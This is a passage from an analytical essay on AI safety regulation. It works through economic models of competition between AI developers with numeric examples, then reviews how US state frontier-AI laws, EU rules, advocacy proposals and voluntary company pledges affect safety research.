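If we make the specialist less capable by doubling its costs, unregulated safety falls to 0.375, and floors between 0.25 and 0.375 make the product less safe than it would be with no floor. In the worst case, safety falls by a third, compared with a quarter at the original costs. This suggests that a weak rule on AI applications would do the most damage where the application companies are bad at safety.

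The model can show how one firm may respond when a rule constrains the other. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that it does not measure any existing law and can't be used to decide whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

### When helping the weaker developer makes AI less safe

In other models, developers compete in a race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of computing power affects safety. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If a disaster occurs, no developer gets the prize, and all may suffer further losses.

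The effect of computing prices on safety depends on how much harder it is to make a powerful system safe. In the model, a 1 per cent increase in performance lowers safety by about θ per cent unless the developer spends more on safety. If both performance and safety grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, a developer who buys four times as much of each multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 4 to the power (0.5 − 0.5θ). If the odds started at 9 to 1 and θ is 0.5, they improve to about 12.7 to 1. If θ is 2, they fall to 4.5 to 1, and the chance of a disaster rises from 10 to about 18 per cent. Making computing power more expensive for everyone therefore improves safety when θ is 2 but not when it is 0.5.

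The effect of helping one developer also depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues compare a developer that is good at turning computing power into performance with one that is half as good. If θ is high, giving cheaper computing power to the weaker developer is worse for safety than giving it to the stronger one, because it narrows the gap between them and close competitors have more reason to skimp on safety.

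If one developer has nine times the performance of the other, for example, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If either then improved its performance by a tenth, its chance of winning would rise by less than 1 percentage point. If the two were level, the same improvement would raise that chance by about 2.4 points, so each would be more tempted to move computing power from safety to performance.

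If θ is low, the result can reverse. Neither developer has to give up much performance to be safe, so narrowing the gap between them does little harm. Widening it may do more damage, because the weaker developer neglects safety to keep up. The reversal happens fairly easily when either developer could cause a disaster. When only the winner could cause one, helping the stronger developer is better unless higher performance makes safety much easier.

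Jensen and colleagues think a high θ is probably more likely. But when θ is very high, they find that a moderate subsidy to either developer is worse than none. A very large subsidy to one developer improves safety, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size, so the leader gains nothing from performance beyond winning.

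In the model, if one developer thinks safety is hard and the other thinks it is easy, helping the first is reliably better only if they disagree a lot and only the winner can cause a disaster. Helping a slightly more careful developer can make things worse, because its rival responds by cutting corners.

These results don't rule out helping less capable developers. The weaker developer in this model is weaker at performance, not at safety research, and computing power can be used for either. Help that a developer could use only for safety, such as a free safety method or Arbel's tax credit, might reduce the danger without making the race closer. The model also has no minimum standard, and an enforced one would limit how far either developer could cut corners on safety.

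In the model, everyone has full information and developers can't leave the race. The equations are too complicated to solve directly, so Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer on many combinations of parameters. They call the results robust observations rather than mathematical proofs.

### When punishment becomes over-regulation

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the choice further, to whether a team takes or ignores safety precautions in each round of a race. Precautions cost money and slow the team down, but ignoring them raises the risk of a disaster in which the team loses everything it has earned. Teams tend to imitate more successful teams.

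Suppose a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and the prize is so large that other payoffs barely matter. Spread over the rounds a careful team needs to finish, the prize is worth 100 per round. If both teams are careful, each expects 50 per round, but a careful team with a careless rival gets nothing from the prize.

| Risk of disaster if careless | Each team's payoff if both are careful | A careless team's payoff against a careful one | Each team's payoff if both are careless |
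|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 15 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, the teams do better if both are careless. At 50 per cent, both would be better off if both were careful, but each gains by being careless whatever the other does. At 80 per cent, a team with a careful rival prefers to be careful too, and imitation mostly leads to safety. With these speeds, the teams' choices conflict with their shared interests when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent, and Han and colleagues think regulation is needed only in this range.

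In the model, other teams punish a careless rival, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. This slows both the rival and the team that punishes it. If it slows both equally, and by enough to stop the careless team, imitation favours careful teams throughout the range where regulation is needed.

Punishment becomes over-regulation when it slows teams whose risks were worth taking. At a risk of 20 per cent, a penalty that made both teams careful would reduce each one's payoff from 60 to 50. Han and colleagues find that rewards for careful teams don't have this drawback, because they speed up safe development instead of slowing down unsafe development.

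The model counts only the teams' own losses in a disaster. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, a risk of 20 per cent might be far too high, and a penalty that counts as over-regulation in the model might be justified. The level of risk above which the model implies regulation is needed also depends on how much time precautions take. If skipping them tripled a team's speed, that level would be 67 per cent. In the model, an industry therefore needs less regulation when safety is slow and difficult, which seems strange if outsiders bear much of the harm.

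In the model, the teams are equally capable and choose whether to be careful, not how much safety research to do. So the model can help a regulator think about penalties, but it doesn't predict which teams would do safety research to avoid them.

### What developers know and others don't

In some race models, developers have private information. Jensen and colleagues summarise a study by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which developers choose how much to spend on safety without necessarily knowing how capable their rivals are. Making everyone's capability public usually reduces risk, but it might increase it in a very competitive race where a developer can practically guarantee victory by skimping on safety. The study is about what rivals know, but a regulator that learned the same facts could also use them to set a standard.

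*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that privately learns about a technology's harms and benefits while developing it, and a regulator that doesn't know what the developer might find out. In this model, the policy with the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns, is to put no extra tax on research up to a fixed limit and then stop it. Below the limit, the developer bears the full consequences of its decision to go on, so it remains as sensitive as possible to bad news. The limit protects society from a developer that stays slightly too optimistic for too long. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit as it does so.

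That is an argument for strict limits when the regulator knows little, but the limits are on development, not on how safe the technology must be. The developer can stop or continue but can't make the technology safer by doing more safety research. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reach a related conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which models algorithms whose potential harm is uncertain. They find that requiring approval or testing isn't enough to get the best outcome, but that combining testing with liability for harm comes close if testing is cheap.

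Hidden progress also affects whether developers can slow down together. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

Each of two firms chooses how fast to advance its AI capability, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed below full speed. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The firms can either race at full speed or keep pace with the threshold.

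Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk is constant whenever a firm is above the threshold. If the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time, firms level at the threshold can't keep to a safe pace in equilibrium, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, keeping to a safe pace is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times no longer is.

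In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind always goes at full speed until it catches up. A leader that isn't too far above the safety threshold may wait for it. In one of the paper's examples, a leader at the threshold advances only as fast as the threshold does until a slightly weaker rival catches up, and then both go at the safe speed. But if the rival would keep racing after it caught up, the leader does slightly better by racing immediately.

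AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time when the risk is 0.9, but only about 0.09 when the risk is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could help by reporting on models before release.

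The firm here hides how powerful its model is, whereas the capable developer in the two-period example hides how cheaply it can make its model safe. An evaluator inside the company could probably help with both, but would have to check for each separately, because measuring what an unreleased model can do won't reveal whether the company has a working safety method it has decided not to use.

The safety threshold in this model rises by itself. Firms can't speed it up by doing research, and no regulator sets a standard, so the model can't show whether a technology-forcing standard works. It does show why a standard that sped up safety research might be useful. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, a risk of only 0.2 would be enough to make pacing possible. Safety research would then make it easier for competitors to restrain themselves, as well as making each AI model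 safer. But if the risk instead grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI under ten assumptions about safety technology, since nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Moving computing power into safety research early reduces risk most consistently. A ceiling on risk is less reliable, and its effect ranges from lowering risk by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24.

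A risk ceiling resembles a technology-forcing standard because it sets a result that developers may not yet know how to achieve. But safety research can't undo a breach of the ceiling that happens before the research has produced anything. Delaying development at a late stage can still be worthwhile, for example if safety research becomes much more productive once researchers have more capable models. A regulator that doesn't know whether this will happen has a reason to combine a strict future standard with a requirement to start research now.

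### What the models have in common

The models differ so much that their predictions are hard to compare directly, but their assumptions can be set side by side.

| Model | Is capability private? | Is safety research a choice? | Can the standard change? | What happens to the weaker developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | No | Yes | No | It is a downstream firm, which can lose nearly all its profit if only it faces a floor |
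| Jensen and colleagues | No | Yes | There is no standard, only cheaper computing power | It may cut corners, and helping it can make its rival do so too |
| Han and colleagues | No | Only whether to take precautions | There is no standard, only fixed penalties and rewards | The teams are equally capable |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, unless developers reveal it | Yes | There is no standard | Revealing capability usually reduces the risk it faces |
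| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The developer's knowledge of harm is private | No | Yes, if the regulator learns too | There is only one developer |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, until release, in one version | No | There is no standard | It races until it catches up |

In the models where developers choose how much safety research to do, the regulator either has complete information or doesn't set a standard. The models that combine private information with regulation don't include safety research as a choice. None of the models covers how a less capable developer responds as a standard gets stricter.

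### Adding a regulator that learns

The model by Laufer and colleagues already includes a choice about safety work, so we can add the missing features to it. Suppose the general-purpose developer is equally likely to be capable, with c₀ = 16 as before, or less capable, with c₀ = 32, and only the developer knows which. The specialist's costs stay at 16, and the two firms still share revenue equally.

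There is no regulation in the first period. In the second, the regulator sets floors for both firms to maximise their expected combined profit. A regulator that also cared about harm to others would set higher floors but face the same difficulty.

| What the regulator believes | Floor on the developer | Floor on the specialist | Capable developer's profit | Less capable developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
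| The developer is capable | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| It could be either | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.89 | 3.11 |
| The developer is less capable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5 | 4 |

If developers considered only the first period, a capable one would choose a safety level of 0.25 and earn 3, while a less capable one would choose 0.125 and earn 2.5. The regulator could then tell them apart. A capable developer can hide its ability by also choosing 0.125. This lowers its first-period earnings from 3 to 2.75 but raises its second-period earnings from 4 to 4.89, because the regulator learns nothing about its ability. It therefore hides, and its first-period spending on safety falls from 1 to 0.25.

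The less capable developer is also worse off, as in the earlier two-period example. It has to meet a floor of 0.33 instead of 0.25, which raises its second-period safety spending from 2 to 3.56 and cuts its profit from 4 to 3.11.

The less capable developer can prove its limits here only by doing no safety work in the first period. It would lose 0.5 by doing so and gain 0.89 later. A capable developer would lose 1 and gain only 1, so it has no reason to do the same. Before regulation arrives, then, either the capable developer does less safety research to hide its ability, or the less capable developer does less to prove its limits.

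The regulator could prevent this by setting the middle pair of floors, 0.33 and 0.83, at the start and not changing them. Both kinds of developer would comply in both periods, and neither could gain by doing less. In the first period, a capable developer would spend 1.78 on safety and a less capable one 3.56. Without regulation, they would spend 1 and 0.5 respectively if they ignored the future. The regulator would never learn which kind of developer it faced, but it would get more early research from both.

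This works only because the less capable developer can meet the middle floors without losing money. If its costs were 80 instead of 32, it would make a loss at a floor of 0.33 and withdraw. The specialist would then have no model to build on and would lose its business too. In a real market, the specialist could probably switch to another developer's model, which would give a capable developer the same reason to show its progress as in Puller's model.

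## Do present AI rules and proposals force safety research?

The three American state laws on the most advanced AI models require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but they don't specify how safe a model has to be. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

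AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A developer that set its danger threshold too high for any of its models to reach might still comply.

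Large developers in California must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

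These duties resemble those of a law that makes developers publish the safety tests they already run. They don't require anyone to invent a safer way of building a model, though a developer may learn something from writing its methods down, and the state will learn more.

The European rules require more. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI safety frameworks by a Washington research centre, lists four duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of the most advanced models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting incidents and keeping the model secure. The Act words these duties broadly and leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's state-of-the-art requirement is a best-practice rule for a leader that already uses the best methods, but a developer behind the leader may have to improve its methods a lot to meet it.

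Signatories of the Code also have to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. The similarity exception probably helps developers behind the frontier most, because they can rely on evidence about someone else's model. It saves them money but also gives them less reason to study their own model.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of leading developers | What it asks of developers behind them |
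|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, though signing the Code is voluntary | Keep up with the state of the art and help to advance it | Adopt methods that leaders already use |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework, as most already did | Write a framework, if they are large enough |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same, with faster incident reports | The same as in California |
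| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | The same, plus the audit |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |

*SB 813* (2026), as published by GovBuddy, gives a California agency until January 2028 to decide how it will approve "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a developer might pay for one to protect itself in court. CIO Dive reports that a companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Together, the two laws might create a market for safety evidence, but only if developers want to buy it.

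### Do the laws copy what the industry already does?

CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Two of those laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, themselves state that the major developers have already voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Both say they make reporting compulsory because some developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient.

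So the laws match what the leading developers were doing, and some other developers were doing much less. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A company that had never done such tests would probably have to start, because it would otherwise have little to put in its framework. But it could use tests that others had developed.

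Illinois is a partial exception to the CSIS finding. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act also requires annual audits, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The bill doesn't require the auditor to judge whether following the framework makes the model safe enough.

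The bills lost their more forceful provisions before becoming law. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models. This could have been a technology-forcing standard, depending on how the state defined the risk, because a developer with a high-risk model would have had to make it safer or keep it off the market. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the state cut back the requirements after pressure from the technology industry.

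California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. If that requirement had covered copies that other people had already downloaded, nobody would have known how to comply, so it would have forced developers to invent new technology, mainly those that publish their models' weights. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes the shutdown requirement.

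CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states quickly moving towards the same text. A draft federal bill released for discussion in June 2026 uses the same main elements and would block state laws on AI development for three years. A developer that thinks Congress may soon replace state laws has less reason to prepare for stricter ones.

### A promise the developer can rewrite

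The new laws do change one thing for the leaders, who now risk a fine as well as their reputation if they break their own frameworks. The fine is at most $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

Suppose a developer's framework includes a promise to adopt a safeguard that would take $20 million of research to develop. Even if the state were certain to find out that the developer had skipped the research, it would have to fine the developer for 20 separate violations, at California's maximum of $1 million each, to make skipping the research as expensive as doing it. Bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine, but the fine alone would not make the research worth paying for.

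SB 53 also lets a developer change the standard it set for itself. The developer can legally delete the promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This arrangement may even discourage ambitious promises, because a developer can be penalized for breaking its promises and can avoid this penalty by promising little. The effect should be strongest for less capable developers, because each promise costs them more to keep. If customers and investors rewarded strong frameworks, capable developers would promise more than less capable ones could afford to, and the regulator could learn something about each developer's costs. Without such a reward, both kinds of developer have reason to promise little, and the regulator learns little about their costs.

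New York has put more effort into enforcement since October. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November and launched a research centre that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Reviewers may well notice a weak framework, but the RAISE Act doesn't mention any power to set a minimum level of safety. It does let the new AI office add reporting and publication requirements.

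### Whom the laws reach

Whether the laws cover a developer depends on how much computing was used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, and on how much money the developer earns or spends.

| Rule | Computing threshold | Money threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10²³ operations | None |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European AI Office | None |
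| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315, basic duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315, full duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (not yet law) | None | Over $5 million of computing for the model and over $100 million for all models in a year |

The American threshold is ten times higher than the threshold for the EU's strictest duties. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing models use, listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By those estimates, the state laws would fully apply only to OpenAI and xAI. But New York expects Anthropic to register too, so the estimates probably miss some models. The laws also count computing used to refine a model after its original training, which is hard to estimate from outside.

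A developer that has trained a model above the threshold but earns $500 million or less must publish a basic report with each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a framework. In all three texts, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

None of these thresholds measures how much research a developer needs to make its model safe, and a developer is less capable in the economic sense when it needs more. A young company with a huge training budget and a weak safety team could avoid the full duties because it has little revenue. A developer with a weak safety team inside a large corporation would still face them, because the laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies. A developer that trains a cheap but powerful model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the rules for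 frontier developers, even if it struggles to make the model safe.

The California legislature made this choice deliberately, saying it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that their models might become dangerous enough to need another law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology instead recommends each year whether to update the definitions.

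When it does so, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. These criteria are sensible, but they rule out a threshold based on what safety costs a developer, since only the developer knows that cost. So a law that exempts small firms to save them paperwork also exempts some of the developers whose research it might be most useful to force.

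SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid one mistake by putting their duties on the AI model's developer. In a theoretical model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule can make a product less safe if it applies only to the company that builds on someone else's AI model.

### A floor that can only rise

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed federal rules that would go much further. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a regulator would set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework and review them on a fixed cycle. The regulator would draw on developers' published commitments and research, the government's own technical analysis, independent research and inspection findings. Each review could raise the standards but not lower them.

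The plan covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would include a company that spends heavily but earns little. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

Whether this is technology-forcing depends on how the regulator uses it. The blueprint says that standards should reflect best practices, which suggests a rule based on what leading developers already do. But it also says that proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could apparently demand more than anyone had yet achieved. It adds that development or deployment should stop while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute, which would give a developer without a convincing safeguard a very strong reason to look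 for one.

ARI gives several reasons for the plan. State laws make developers publish frameworks without ensuring that the frameworks are adequate. Companies should advise on the standards because they know the most about their own technology, but they shouldn't write the rules that bind them. Developers can currently weaken their own commitments whenever they like, and a minimum standard that can never be lowered would prevent this. These arguments are mainly about protecting the public, so the plan's effect on research has to be worked out from the theory.

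A rule against lowering the standard makes mistakes last longer. In the earlier example with one developer, suppose the regulator is considering raising the standard from 2 to 4 for three review cycles. If the developer is capable, society gains 2 in each cycle. If it is less capable, it leaves the market and society loses 3 in each cycle. The regulator should raise the standard only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the developer is capable. If it could return the standard to 2 after one bad cycle, society would lose 3 from a mistake instead of 9, and the regulator would need to be only about 33 per cent sure.

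But that lower figure assumes a capable developer complies as soon as it can. If the floor can fall, the developer earns more by staying out of the market for one cycle and claiming that level 4 is impossible. It then earns 7 in each of the other two cycles, or 14 in total, compared with 3 if it complies throughout. If the floor can't fall, staying out gains it nothing. ARI's rule may therefore make the regulator more cautious about raising standards, but it gives capable developers a much stronger reason to do the research once the regulator has raised them.

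However, the whole scheme, including this promise, ends after nine years unless Congress renews it. A developer that dislikes the floor might put off expensive research in the last year or two and hope that Congress lets the scheme lapse.

If the floor rises after a developer demonstrates stronger measures, the leaders face the ratchet effect again. Leaders with similar costs might all keep their best safeguards secret until after a review, as Japanese television makers seem to have done. A developer with a clear advantage might instead disclose its safeguards before the review, because a higher floor would hurt its rivals more than itself. Nobody seems to know how similar leading AI developers' safety costs are.

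The examiners would make it harder to hide a safeguard that already exists. They would visit regularly, like the Federal Reserve's staff at the largest American banks, and their findings would inform the next review. But a developer that expected this might avoid the research altogether, because examiners can more easily find a method that a company has shelved than tell that it chose not to look for one.

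The plan would give less capable developers some help. The regulator would publish every framework in a catalogue, and each framework would have to explain how its developer tests for each risk and why those tests are sufficient. Less capable developers could learn from the catalogue what the leaders do, though probably not every detail of how they do it. They would also have to meet a minimum standard that partly reflects what the leaders have achieved. Most of their extra research would then go into catching up, and a developer would leave the market if meeting the standard cost more than the market was worth to it.

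### Stopping releases without saying why

The strongest pressure on American developers in 2026 may have come from direct federal intervention. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively limited deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and criticizes its unspecified criteria. CSIS describes more limited formal measures. An export-control directive blocked people who aren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, and an executive order set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access.

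Losing a release would cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. But if the developer doesn't know what the government wants, it can't tell how much research would be enough.

Suppose the two developers in the earlier example have to do their research before they find out whether the government will require level 2 or level 4. They know only that the two levels are equally likely. A developer that the government blocks earns nothing. If the capable developer aims for level 4, it spends 8 and makes a profit of 1. If it aims for level 2, it spends 2 and has an even chance of earning 9, for an expected profit of 2.5. It therefore aims for level 2. The less capable developer also aims for level 2, where it spends 4 and expects a profit of 0.5.

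| | Capable developer's research | Less capable developer's research |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces level 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Government announces level 4 | 8 | 0 (gives up) |
| Government keeps the level secret | 2 | 4 |

Compared with announcing the level in advance, secrecy reduces the capable developer's average research from 5 to 2 and raises the less capable developer's from 2 to 4. The less capable developer keeps going because a lower level might be enough. With slightly higher costs it would give up, so its extra research is a weak argument for secrecy. The loss of research by the capable developer seems more serious, because sometimes no model on the market would meet the government's requirement.

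### What companies promise on their own

Under a voluntary commitment, a developer sets its own standard and can also change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

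Kleit described the same problem for governments. A company can easily pledge to pause when it doesn't expect to have to. Once pausing would mean losing customers to a rival, the company has a good reason to change its mind, and nobody outside can hold it to the pledge. The new version is weaker but may be more believable, because the company promises to stop only when stopping would hurt it less.

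Less capable developers would probably find it even harder to keep an unconditional pledge. A developer that needs more research to reach a given level of safety would have to pause for longer, and if it were also behind in the race, it would have no lead to use up during the pause. A pledge that applies only to developers with a lead would not require a trailing developer to pause.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change. The law would not stop a developer from removing such a pledge from its framework if the developer published the change and its reasons.

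ARI claims that each of the three leading developers, which it elsewhere names as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. ARI wants binding federal rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

But companies don't always take the easier course. In April 2026, two months after it weakened its pledge, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding security holes, and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS points out that this was consistent with the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises that leading AI companies signed in 2024, but that no authority could have compelled it. Since the decision was voluntary, another company with the same model might have released it.

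Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to be careful, such as protecting its reputation or avoiding stricter regulation. Either way, the decision shows that a company can restrict a release without a law requiring it to, but not that the company's promises led it to do more safety research.

Project Midas, a group whose tracker CSIS cites, graded how well companies had kept the Seoul commitments. Anthropic got a B minus, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave the best company 34 per cent. These scores suggest that voluntary promises left a lot undone, though each organisation chose its own criteria and both mostly graded procedures rather than research.

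### How to tell whether the laws change research

The documents that developers publish under the three state laws are poor evidence of research, because a developer can publish a longer framework without hiring any researchers. The laws don't require developers to report how many safety researchers they employ, or how much money and computing power those researchers get. They also let developers redact trade secrets, which protects a leading developer's methods but leaves trailing developers with less to learn from.

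California will publish yearly reports on safety incidents from January 2027, and New York will follow a year later. Both states will combine the data and remove the companies' names. The reports may show whether incidents become more common, but they won't show whether a less capable developer responded differently from a leader.

A proper test would need yearly figures for each developer, starting before the law applied to it. The most useful ones would be:

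- the number of people doing safety research, counted separately from lawyers and compliance staff
- the computing power that the developer spends on safety research
- the papers, tools and methods it produces, and whether each one is new or reproduces something that another developer already had

Testing whether SB 53 increased safety research would require figures for developers just below its thresholds as well as those above them. If safety research rose faster after January 2026 among large developers than among companies with slightly less revenue or computing power, that would be some evidence that the law had an effect. If the increase came only from staff who write reports, the law would have raised compliance spending without producing much research.

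The test would be difficult even with good data. Rozendaal and Vollebergh could follow thousands of patent holders, but the state laws fully apply to only a handful of developers. Most of these probably sell in both Europe and the United States, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two sets of rules. Other events could also have raised safety spending in 2026 regardless of the law. CSIS says that the restricted release of Mythos made even the Trump administration significantly more concerned about AI safety, and it may have worried other developers too.

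Two of the states could collect some of the missing figures without a new law. New York's AI office may require additional reporting that would help safety and transparency, which could plausibly include the size of a developer's safety team. In Illinois, auditors will have access to unredacted documents and must assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Neither state could learn much this way about developers below the thresholds.
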